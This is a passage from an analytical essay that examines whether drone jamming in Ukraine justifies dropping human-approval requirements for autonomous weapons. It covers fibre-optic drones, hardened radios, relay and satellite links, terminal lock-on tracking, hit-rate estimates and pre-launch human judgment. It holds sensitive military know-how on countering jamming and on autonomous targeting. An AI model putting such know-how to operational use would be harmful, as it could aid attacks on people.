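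But many of the attacks that jamming stops would have achieved little. The vast majority of Jajcay's flights were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit. Fewer than one mission in ten delivered a precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made. He put the cost of a flight at about $500 and a mortar shell at less than $100, and he could not recall striking any target beyond mortar range. A jammer that stops a drone from hitting a wrecked vehicle again has cut the link without affecting the battle. Jajcay's figures therefore support "often" in the first premise much better than they support "when it matters".

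They are also getting old. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that software that can finish an attack after the link fails has since largely solved the problem. If Axe is right, fewer link failures now ruin the attack, but the link may still fail as often as before.

Fibre-optic cable, by contrast, leaves an enemy fewer links to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that the share of Ukraine's National Guard drones that trail a cable had grown from about a fifth to 70 percent. If radio-controlled drones still failed at Jajcay's rate, jamming would bring down about 9 percent of the Guard's flights, compared with about 25 percent under the earlier mix. These figures are only illustrative, because crews probably choose cable where jamming is worst. The rapid switch to cable is some evidence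 that the jamming was severe.

### Wars other than this one

Small drones are probably jammed more often in Ukraine than in most wars. Russia has large electronic warfare forces, and the front has moved slowly enough for them to cover it densely. Many of the drones were also unusually easy to jam. Those used by Jajcay's team relied on unencrypted analogue radio, and as many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies. He recommended that NATO armies instead buy weapons such as the American Switchblade, which costs more but resists interference better. An army that took this advice, or that fought a militia with few jammers, would probably lose the link less often than his team did.

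In a war over Taiwan, distance would be a bigger problem. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An operator with an antenna 10 metres above the water would lose direct radio contact with a drone on the far side if it flew below about 800 metres. If the drone flew 5 metres above the water, the operator would lose contact after about 22 kilometres. Forces would need satellites or relay aircraft to keep a human in contact with low-flying weapons across the strait, and the enemy could attack either.

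Satellite terminals use narrow beams that reject much of the noise from other directions, so the simple formula is a poor guide to jamming a satellite link. An enemy might do better to attack the satellites, their ground stations or the network that runs them. A jammer beside a bunker affects the drones nearby, but the loss of a satellite network could cut off every weapon that depends on it.

Both sides in Ukraine have experienced this on a smaller scale, for reasons other than enemy action. On February 1, 2026, the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink service. ISW judged that the block was already degrading Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front. Russian forces were looking for alternatives, and had already been using networks in which drones relay signals to one another.

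In October, new restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, limited how fast a terminal in Ukraine could move without losing its connection. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reported that the restrictions took effect overnight without warning and that troops had to cancel combat missions. AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026) reported that commanders had lost drones. The service recovered within days, but in November President Zelenskyy said restrictions were again hampering the interception of Russian drones, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026).

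A Pacific war could follow this pattern, with links that work almost all the time until a whole fleet loses them at once. A failure rate from drone flights in the Donbas would be little help in predicting when such an outage might happen or how long it would last.

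## Ways to keep the operator connected

Jajcay's team flew drones with cheap analogue radios, which are among the easiest links to jam. Armed forces can buy better ones, so the jamming argument depends on its second premise, that no link a force can afford would survive jamming. The most serious challenge to this premise is a glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries the operator's commands as light.

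### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone is an FPV drone with a spool of fibre between its frame and its explosive. One end of the fibre stays with the operator, and the rest unspools as the drone flies. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) compares the drone to the American TOW, a Cold War anti-tank missile that trails a wire.

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, and a hill between it and the operator does not block the picture. The operator has clear video until impact, even when the drone is inside a hangar or among trees. Because the drone transmits no radio signal, the radio detectors that warn troops of approaching FPV drones cannot pick it up. The operator stays in the loop throughout the attack and can still steer away after recognising an ambulance at the last second.

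Russia turned to fibre while both sides were looking to artificial intelligence to overcome jamming. According to the Kyiv Independent, software that picked or followed targets was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on the drone. Russian units began using fibre-optic drones at scale in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and the Atlantic Council credits them with helping to make Ukraine's position there unsustainable. Ukraine made a similar choice. The Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who described machine vision in May 2025 as still "raw", and a company commander who said Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre. Two armies under heavy jamming therefore invested in keeping the pilot connected, though they might choose differently with today's software.

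#### Range and weight

In spring 2025, a drone team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment told the Kyiv Independent that most of the team's spools held 10 kilometres of fibre. By January 2026, most units were flying 15 to 25 kilometres and a few 40 to 50, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported that a Chinese firm was offering reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres in Russia. It is unclear how large a warhead a drone could carry with that much fibre.

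An ordinary spool of fibre already weighs more than a kilogram, and the drones Jajcay flew could lift only 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Builders compensate with a bigger frame, stronger motors and a larger battery, which make the drone slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. A small drone has to give up range instead. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina, 2026) describes the Ukrainian F5, which is small enough for several to fit in a rucksack and carries a kilogram, but flies only 6 kilometres on fibre.

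#### Price

Fibre was cheap until a shortage began to push up prices in late 2025. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4 or $5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. The long Chinese reels on sale in Russia in November 2026 cost about $45 per kilometre. This table shows what spools of different lengths would cost at those prices.

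| Length of fibre | At $4.50 per km | At $20 per km | At $45 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | $45 | $200 | $450 |
| 20 km | $90 | $400 | $900 |
| 50 km | $225 | $1,000 | $2,250 |

The prices in the table roughly match what one buyer paid. Zhluktenko, the analyst who described the Hornet's trouble with Starlink, said in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to "easily $2,500", according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).

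Whether fibre is worth its cost depends on how often radio-controlled drones fail. Jajcay put the cost of a radio-controlled flight at about $500. Adding 20 kilometres of fibre at $20 per kilometre raises it to about $900, ignoring the larger frame and battery, so the fibre pays for itself if the drone hits at least 1.8 times as often. On Jajcay's figures the fibre would not pay for itself, because removing enemy jamming would have raised the hit rate only from 43 to about 62 percent, a factor of about 1.4. But if radio-controlled drones succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time, as CSIS estimated, a fibre-optic drone needs a hit rate of only 18 to 36 percent. At the old price of fibre, it would have paid for itself in both cases.

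Supply may be a harder limit than price. AI data centres add to demand for the same kind of fibre, which bends tightly without losing the signal. Russia used 60 million kilometres of fibre in 2025, 10.5 percent of world output, according to The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold*. Ukrainian drones shut down Russia's only fibre plant that spring, and The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Russian cable makers now depend entirely on China. Ukraine winds its own spools but makes no optical fibre. China produces about 60 percent of the world's supply, so a country at war with China might be unable to buy enough at any reasonable price.

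#### How many drones use it

Ukraine's defence ministry received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its central procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92 percent as many in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Monthly deliveries rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. If Ukraine was using about 200,000 drones of all kinds a month, as Molloy estimated for 2025, the fibre-optic share would have grown from around 15 percent to around 40 percent.

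Other estimates are broadly consistent with this. Serhii Melnyk, an official at Ukraine's 69th centre, told Ukrainska Pravda in January that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share at 32 percent for Ukraine in April. The 70 percent that Vivdych reported in September is for the National Guard alone and may not be typical. Zhluktenko said in May that crews were using fibre less than before, possibly because units that bought their own spools had to find the extra money themselves as fibre prices rose, whereas the ministry had begun letting contract prices rise with the cost of fibre.

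The Russian share is less certain. StrategyPage put it at 24 percent, below Ukraine's, but a Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians seemed to have switched almost completely. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January that Ukraine was still catching up.

#### How the drones fail

Fibre-optic control links can't be jammed, but the fibre can break. Makers use bare glass fibre to save weight, and a kink or an overtightened turn on the spool can ruin it. Most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade, and one crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda about hauling drones to the front under fire and then finding that they were defective. In the air, the fibre can catch on trees, buildings and power lines, and a longer cable is more likely to tangle or break, according to Al Majalla's *How fibre-optic drones are reshaping warfare*. The enemy can also shoot the drone down or hang nets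 over a road, although some Russian pilots have flown underneath the nets. Used fibre shines in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch site.

These problems have been severe for Ukraine. Oleksii Babenko, founder of the drone maker Vyriy, estimated that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones reached their targets 10 to 30 percent of the time at up to 15 kilometres, and up to 50 percent with 10-kilometre spools. UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, which relays his estimate, also cites intercepted communications that put the Russian rate at 80 percent for distances up to 20 kilometres. If both estimates are roughly right, poor manufacturing explains much of Ukraine's failure rate, and better spools would help more than removing the pilot.

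### Radios that are harder to jam

Better radios are usually cheaper than fibre and add little weight. A radio that hops among 100 channels makes the jammer spread its power across them, so a drone can fly about ten times closer to the jammer before losing its commands. The gain is smaller if the jammer can detect each hop and follow it quickly enough.

Unusual frequencies work until the enemy builds jammers for them. The drone maker then has to change frequency, which can mean new transmitters and antennas for every crew. In January 2026, Schwennesen visited a Ukrainian workshop where engineers attached to a strike unit were constantly refining cheap radio and fibre links with private developers. A force whose engineers work this closely with its pilots can keep changing its radios, which would make it harder to jam than a force that buys a single standard model every few years.

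A directional antenna concentrates a radio's power along a beam. If it makes the operator's signal ten times stronger at the drone, the drone can get about three times closer to the jammer. But the antenna has to keep pointing at the drone, which is easier from a tripod than from a moving vehicle. It also helps the video link less, because it rejects jammers off to the side but still picks up one directly behind the target.

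These methods shrink the area in which a jammer works, but they don't remove its advantage of being close to the target. In the last few metres, even a crude jammer may cut the link. By then, though, the operator may have been watching the target for some time and have already decided to attack.

### Relay drones and mesh networks

A relay drone flies between the operator and the attacking drone and repeats the signals in both directions. If the relay is 2 kilometres from the attacking drone and the operator is 10 kilometres away, the relay's signal arrives 25 times stronger than the operator's would at the same power. The relay's height also extends its range. An operator with a 3-metre mast loses direct contact with a drone flying 5 metres above flat ground after about 16 kilometres, while a relay at 400 metres could reach it from about 90 kilometres away.

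The Kyiv Independent described crews in Ukraine already using "signal booster" drones as relays to extend the range of their FPV drones. The relay needs its own battery and often its own pilot, but it can return and fly again, so its cost is spread over many attacks. Its height also puts it in view of more enemy jammers and air defences. Losing a crew's only relay breaks the link to every drone it was serving.

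A mesh network reduces this weakness by letting drones relay each other's messages, so a message can take another route if one drone is lost. If three separate routes each have a 30 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail less than 3 percent of the time. But a jammer that covers the whole area can make them fail together, which removes most of the benefit. Each extra relay also adds delay and uses some of the network's capacity, which matters more for steering by video than for sending a short message.

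### Satellite terminals

A satellite terminal on the drone points upwards, away from most jammers on the ground. It also works beyond the horizon, and Babenko told Militarnyi that an operator could fly the drone "from a café in Kyiv". He said a Starlink terminal costs about 18,000 hryvnias, or roughly $420 at the exchange rate he used, compared with $700 for 35 kilometres of bare fibre. Fibre at that price costs $20 per kilometre, so the terminal is cheaper for any flight beyond about 21 kilometres.

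The satellite terminal has weaknesses that fibre does not. The Hornet can lose its satellite signal in a steep dive, just when the operator most needs to see the target. A force that relies on Starlink also depends on a private company, and Ukrainian troops had to cancel missions in October 2026 when SpaceX's restrictions took effect. A second satellite network, or one the force owns, would remedy this. A large state could afford either, but they would be expensive for a small one.

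### How little a human decision needs

Steering a drone by video takes a continuous stream of pictures, but approving a target may take only one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, allowed for 50 kilobits per second in its CODE programme. That would be too little for steering by video but might be enough for approving targets. As Atherton put it, the human moves from piloting one machine to commanding several through short messages.

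A slower link is also harder to jam. A digital video stream might need 5 megabits per second, a hundred times CODE's limit of 50 kilobits per second. At the lower rate, the same transmitter can put a hundred times as much energy into each bit, so the link can in principle tolerate a hundred times as much noise. An operator's reply that identifies the target, approves the attack and proves that it came from the right person could fit into a few hundred bits, so a radio could send it even more slowly and repeat it several times.

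Getting the picture to the human is harder. Alexander Kott of the Army Research Laboratory told Atherton that finding the bandwidth to send data back would be "an enormous challenge". Scharre estimated that CODE's link could carry one low-resolution snapshot every other second, but only "in principle". A 12-kilobyte picture may be enough to recognise a tank in a field, but it may not show whether a van has a red cross on its side or whether the people next to it are armed. The software also selects what to photograph and how closely to crop it, so the operator could approve an attack without seeing a child at the edge of the scene.

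Delay is another problem. If a snapshot takes two seconds to arrive and the operator takes the five seconds that ARI proposes as a minimum, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved nearly 120 metres. The drone must therefore track the truck by itself so that it attacks the one the operator approved. If ten drones share the 50 kilobits, each can send a picture only once every 20 seconds.

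Low-bandwidth approval therefore works better for strikes on large military objects away from civilians than for strikes on a busy street. It still weakens the second premise considerably, because jamming that prevents an operator from flying a drone by hand may leave enough of a link for the operator to approve a strike.

### Missions that these links do not cover

These methods fall short most clearly at long range. Crews have flown fibre-optic drones out to 50 kilometres, but the Asia Pacific Defence Reporter argues that the added weight and limited payload make such drones poor weapons against distant command posts, fortified positions and critical infrastructure. Russia's V2U, which selects its own targets, reaches up to 60 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine has tested a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to Ukraine's digital minister, can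 find and strike targets autonomously. At those distances the operator needs a satellite or a chain of relays. If the enemy can deny both, the argument's premise holds for any target that nobody could choose before launch.

Large numbers of drones are hard to control even when every link works. A fibre-optic drone normally occupies one pilot for the whole flight, and a soldier in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade told CEPA that preparation time was a drawback. Software can relieve some of this workload. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's defence industry claimed in 2025 that an operator could switch between several FPV drones while the others cruised by themselves. That would save labour between attacks, but a hundred drones arriving together would still require more decisions than one person could sensibly make. This argument against human-in-the-loop requirements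 rests on limited human attention and would apply even without jamming.

Very fast targets leave a human no time to approve each shot from a gun such as the Phalanx, even over a perfect link, so the gun's automatic fire is not evidence that links fail.

The second premise is therefore false for many attacks on vehicles and positions within about 20 kilometres, where a force with a steady supply of fibre can keep a pilot connected until impact. It is more plausible for weapons that hunt moving targets far behind the front when satellites are unavailable. A rule could exempt those weapons from human approval, but that would not justify exempting short-range drones whose operators can stay in control through fibre.

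## How terminal lock-on works and how well it performs

A fibre-optic drone needs its operator connected until impact. Terminal lock-on needs the link only until the operator has marked a target.

Terminal lock-on suits the way Russian troops place many of their jammers. CSIS found that the troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot marks the target from 500 metres away, the drone no longer needs a link by the time it comes within the jammer's range. At 70 kilometres an hour, it covers the 500 metres by itself in about 26 seconds.

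Lock-on also helps when nobody is jamming. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among drone pilots' problems. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, whereas software on the drone can react to the picture almost at once.

### From marking the target to impact

Drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot enters a code before the mission to enable the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. The pilot then flies manually towards the target area while watching a display of radio interference levels. If jamming becomes severe, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

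Once the pilot has found a target and activated the lock, the software takes over the steering. It stores the appearance of whatever the pilot marked and looks for it in each new video frame. Many times a second, it measures how far the object is from the drone's heading and turns the drone to correct the difference. The camera and computer are both on board, so none of this needs a radio. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank while the link works, but if the link fails, the drone continues towards the object it was following.

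Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from one such attack. The drone lost its signal several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, a menu showed that the system was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the word on the screen changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flew on without further input. The software had a target to follow only because the pilot had regained the link in time to mark one.

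In 2025, a reporter for the news site WhoWhatWhy watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test its system near Kyiv. The operator locked on to an old Lada driving along a test road, a green marker turned red, and the drone dived by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control and aborted the attack to save the car for the next test. An operator can therefore still call off a strike after lock-on with some systems, but in this test that was possible only because the link was working.

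Guided missiles have worked in similar ways for decades. The gunner of an American Javelin anti-tank missile frames the target in a thermal sight before launch, and the missile then follows the target's heat image by itself. Longer-range versions of Israel's Spike missile can lock on after launch, because the operator sees the picture from the missile's nose and can choose a target during flight. A drone with terminal lock-on is closer to the Spike, though it usually has more time to search for a target.

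Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quotes an engineer at the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics who in 2023 called drones with terminal lock-on "a poor man's Javelin". A Javelin missile costs more than $100,000, while an FPV drone costs several hundred. Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper camera, and crews blame poor cameras for some of the failures described below.

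### Following a patch of image and recognising a vehicle

A simple tracker stores a small patch of the picture around the marked point, then searches nearby in each new frame for the area that best matches it. It has no information about what the object is, so it can follow a bunker, a doorway or a vehicle that its developers never anticipated. But the target grows in the picture as the drone approaches, and its shape changes if it turns, so the tracker has to keep updating the stored patch. Each update can take in a little more of the background, and after enough updates the tracker may be following a bush beside the truck instead of the truck itself.

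Developers train a recogniser on many labelled pictures of trucks, tanks and other objects, and it then searches each frame for anything that resembles them. If a truck disappears behind a tree, the recogniser can find it again on the other side, but it may find a different truck instead.

| Situation | Patch tracker | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Target passes behind a tree | May stay on the tree | Can find the vehicle again, or may settle on another |
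| Smoke covers the target | Loses the patch or follows the smoke | Detects nothing until the smoke clears |
| Similar vehicle close by | May jump across if the two overlap in the picture | May treat them as the same vehicle |
| Poor light | Has too little contrast to match | Misses the vehicle or mislabels something else |

Soldiers have reported problems of both kinds. "Michael", who commanded the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, found that a system could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025). Summer foliage made this harder. Heorhii Volkov, a drone commander in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. Mistaking a puddle for a vehicle is a recognition error, because a tracker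 that only follows a patch of the image can drift from a truck to a puddle but does not identify either.

It can be hard to tell from video which kind of error occurred. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Either a drifting patch or a recogniser that mistook the debris for a vehicle could have caused this. Breaking Defense reported that an independent analysis from the following month suggested Russia had switched off the Lancet's AI guidance. It added that nobody could tell from video alone whether the moving box on a Lancet operator's screen guided the drone or only highlighted the target for a human.

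Many newer systems combine the two methods. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Mex, the Ukrainian pilot whose 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank depended on such a system, told Reuters that it has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If Mex places the marker when the drone is 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, the software moves the marker onto the car. This helps a pilot with a shaky picture, but it also gives the software some influence over what the drone hits, which bears on whether the strike is still entirely the operator's decision.

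The distance at which either method works depends heavily on the camera. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Earlier that year, CSIS gave an average range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Both could be true, because cameras differ in how much detail they capture at a distance. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide covers a width of 1 kilometre, so a truck 5 metres long fills about three pixels, too few to recognise it. A 10-degree lens would give the truck about 37 pixels, but few pilots could fly with such a narrow view. The longer ranges probably came from drones with better cameras, a second lens or larger targets.

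### The 80 percent figure

The most widely cited estimate, from CSIS, is that autonomous navigation, including guidance on the final approach, raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a figure of 80 percent was already circulating. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-guided FPV drones could reach a hit rate of about 80 percent, and The Christian Science Monitor repeated the prediction that November. By March 2025, developers were claiming to have achieved 80 percent. An undated Robotics Press profile of The Fourth Law gives a more modest improvement of two to four times, but does not explain how it was measured.

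| Origin of the figure | Date | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, in The Christian Science Monitor | July 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Officials and companies interviewed by CSIS | Early 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Developers, in Euromaidan Press | March 2025 | Not given | 80% |
| Head of The Fourth Law, in WhoWhatWhy | 2025 | About 10% | Not given |
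| Company profile by Robotics Press | Undated | Not given | 2–4 times the unguided rate |

How much lock-on improves success rates depends on the pilots it is compared with. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. If lock-on achieves 70 to 80 percent, it multiplies the average pilot's success rate by about five or more, and a highly skilled pilot's by 1.4 to 2.7. Michael disputed even this smaller advantage, saying that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could reach 80 percent by hand. Lock-on may therefore do more to raise ordinary pilots to the standard of good ones than to improve on the best. Consistent with this, CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day.

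It is also unclear which flights the figures include. The hit rate for all launches is:

hits per launch = (share of drones that get as far as marking a target) × (share of marked targets that they hit)

If 60 percent of drones get far enough to lock on to a target and 80 percent of those hit it, 48 percent of launches succeed. Counting only the drones that locked on would give a success rate of 80 percent for the same flights. For 70 percent of all launches to succeed with the same hit rate after lock-on, 87.5 percent of drones would have to lock on. That seems high for a front where pilots sometimes lose contact soon after launch.

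Jajcay's record allows a rough check on whether lock-on could achieve a 70 to 80 percent success rate. Roughly 53 percent of his team's flights reached their targets, including drones that hit but did not explode. Without enemy jamming, about 77 percent would have reached their targets, and about 62 percent would have both reached them and exploded. A 70 to 80 percent rate is therefore plausible if success means reaching the target and lock-on works for nearly every jammed drone. It would be hard to achieve if the drone must also explode, because better steering doesn't fix a faulty fuse.

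CSIS adds that operators expect these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. This imprecision hardly matters against a van, but a tank can take such a hit and still be able to fight, because most of its armour is too thick for a small warhead.

None of these rates comes from a controlled test, which would compare flights of the same drones at the same targets with the software on and off. The trials near Kyiv that WhoWhatWhy watched were a demonstration by the seller, which chose the car, the road and the angles of attack. They are good evidence that a drone can lock on to a moving car and dive at it, but they don't show how often drones hit their targets in combat.

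### Why early users gave up on it

Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of Twist Robotics, says AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in Ukraine in March 2024. By June, interest had collapsed. By his account, another company had begun selling cheap kits that soldiers had to install themselves, without training. Many units configured them badly, saw that the guidance did not work and stopped buying it. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame a competitor, but even if his account is right, it is a weakness of the kits that they failed when ordinary units set them up.

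Doubts continued through the summer of 2025. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that did badly against vehicles on uneven ground. Volkov found it most useful against a target that was already burning and easy to see. In one operation, his team turned the software on only after the first drone had hit. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, considered fibre-optic control far more effective because the software often failed in unusual situations.

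These accounts conflict with what developers told CSIS. VGI-9 can supposedly hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can supposedly lock on from 1 kilometre and strike within about 90 centimetres of its aim point, even when the target is moving at 64 kilometres an hour. These figures might hold on an open road in good light but not for a truck bouncing along a forest track. The soldiers' reports deserve more weight as a guide to combat in 2024 and early 2025, because the soldiers had less to gain from exaggerating. But they were describing particular products, and software can improve within months.

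By March 2025, the defence journalist David Hambling judged that Russia seemed to have solved the Lancet's lock-on problems and was using the function in about a third of Lancet attacks. Lancets carry more powerful processors than most Ukrainian FPV drones, so cheaper systems would not necessarily improve too. By November, though, Ukrainian pilots such as Mex were relying on lock-on. People in the industry still told Reuters that the software often needed improvement and that its performance varied with battlefield conditions.

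### Price and adoption

The Fourth Law's module contains a camera and a small computer, and cost $50 to $100 when CSIS reported on it. The company's TFL-1, a version for the final approach, costs $50 according to Robotics Press. Max Makarchuk, AI lead at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, estimated in 2025 that simple AI targeting cost about $150 per drone.

Even at the highest of these prices, lock-on is much cheaper than fibre. By Makarchuk's estimate, it adds $150, or 30 percent, to the cost of Jajcay's $500 flight, while 20 kilometres of fibre adds $400. At that price, the software pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 30 percent of its former value, from 15 to about 20 percent for a typical crew or from 43 to 56 percent for Jajcay's. A drone with lock-on can also carry a heavier payload than one that has to lift a spool of fibre. However,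 Euromaidan Press reported that pilots facing a steep price for an upgrade often preferred to buy another drone.

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of the number it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side had yet used such drones at scale. By November, Ukraine had introduced dozens of AI targeting systems, and Reuters reported that some of them were in thousands of drones. More than 50 Ukrainian military units use the TFL-1 module, according to a Robotics Press profile. The profile reads like an automated investor briefing and omits how many drones each unit flies, so the figure is only a rough sign that the module has spread beyond a few trial units.

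Axe dates the large-scale adoption of lock-on in short-range FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which Ukraine uses against supply routes up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. These drones began attacking Russian convoys relentlessly that spring. The software may be easier to use on fixed-wing drones than on quadcopters. The manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras said that guidance on the final approach normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In 2025, Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, considered AI targeting most effective at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed targets such as radars. The attacks on moving convoys suggest that it has since improved, but Axe gives no hit rate.

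In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described how its middle-strike drones work (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). An operator flies the drone to a chosen area. Onboard software then navigates by comparing the ground with satellite pictures, recognises military equipment, places a marker on it and steers the dive. This is terminal lock-on if an operator approves the marked target, and onboard target selection if nobody does, even though the equipment may be identical. Ukraine requires a human to verify targets, so these drones presumably need a working link after they have found something to attack. Valle (2026), in the Norwegian engineering magazine article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise describes drones that people still fly by hand, with neural networks to recognise objects and steer the last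 stretch.

Official descriptions of AI in an attack can also be hard to interpret. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports a Ukrainian claim that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal. Shipovich said of the same operation, in June 2025, that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported their operators, and made no decisions about targets. The two accounts may describe different parts of the flight, so the headline does not establish that the attack succeeded because of lock-on.

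Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, also use this method. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) describes the LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor used against Russian long-range drones such as the Shahed. The system highlights an aircraft up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator checks it and presses a button, and the interceptor flies to it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the warhead. LITAVRs built since March 2026 include the system at no extra charge because the manufacturer accepted a smaller profit. Each costs 83,000 hryvnias, or about $1,900. An aircraft against open sky is usually easier to follow than a truck among trees, so success against aircraft would not show that the same software works equally well against ground targets.

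### Attacks that lock-on cannot rescue

Lock-on doesn't help if the drone loses its link before the pilot has marked a target, which can happen soon after launch. Cruise mode can carry the drone through a band of interference, but only blindly and in a straight line, and the pilot needs the link back on the other side. If a commander knows only that trucks use a certain road, the pilot has no target to mark before the drone arrives.

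Jajcay did not record how far his team's drones were from their targets when jamming brought them down, so his figures cannot show how many lock-on would have saved. If half of the jammed drones had come close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and had then done as well as the ones that were never jammed, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 53 percent. On those assumptions, a $50 module would have paid for itself, a $100 module would barely have done so, and a $150 module would not have.

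A defender can try to break the link before the pilot can mark a target. A jammer beside the target needs 64 times the power to produce the same signal strength at 2 kilometres as at 250 metres, and a powerful transmitter is easier for the enemy to locate and attack. Placing jammers further forward takes less power, but the defender then needs enough of them to cover every approach. Better cameras help the attacker by letting the pilot mark a target from further away, but they don't help against a truck that stays hidden under trees until the link is lost.

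## Whether human control needs a live link

The jamming argument's third premise is that a force can meet a human-in-the-loop requirement only over a live link. Terminal lock-on is a counterexample, because a pilot who marks a truck on the screen has approved an attack on that truck, and losing the video a second later does not undo the approval. Someone who picks out a bridge or a radar station from photographs before launch has likewise approved an attack on it.

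Some people go further and argue that human control does not depend on the link, because the decision that matters comes before launch. If so, even a weapon that finds its own target while cut off could be under human control.

### Judgment before launch

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people should stop using the word "loop". He thinks it falsely suggests that someone supervises a weapon throughout an attack, which is not true of many weapons already in service. He asks instead for an informed human decision before anyone uses force, and for a person who remains accountable for the result. He tests this idea on four weapons.

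The Phalanx gun has defended American warships since 1980, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A human normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, because a commander authorised the gun to protect the ship and an operator decided to switch modes.

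Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile for places where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its sensor, searches for a target with image-recognition software and flies at what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares it to the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and says the difference is that the new sensor is smarter. But a pilot who fires an AIM-120 normally has a particular aircraft on radar, whereas a missile that starts searching after launch may find one the pilot never detected.

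The third weapon is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a human pilot, who oversees its use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander would send into a war zone to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft would identify the bombers and launch missiles by themselves, and the commander would be responsible for the aircraft's actions.

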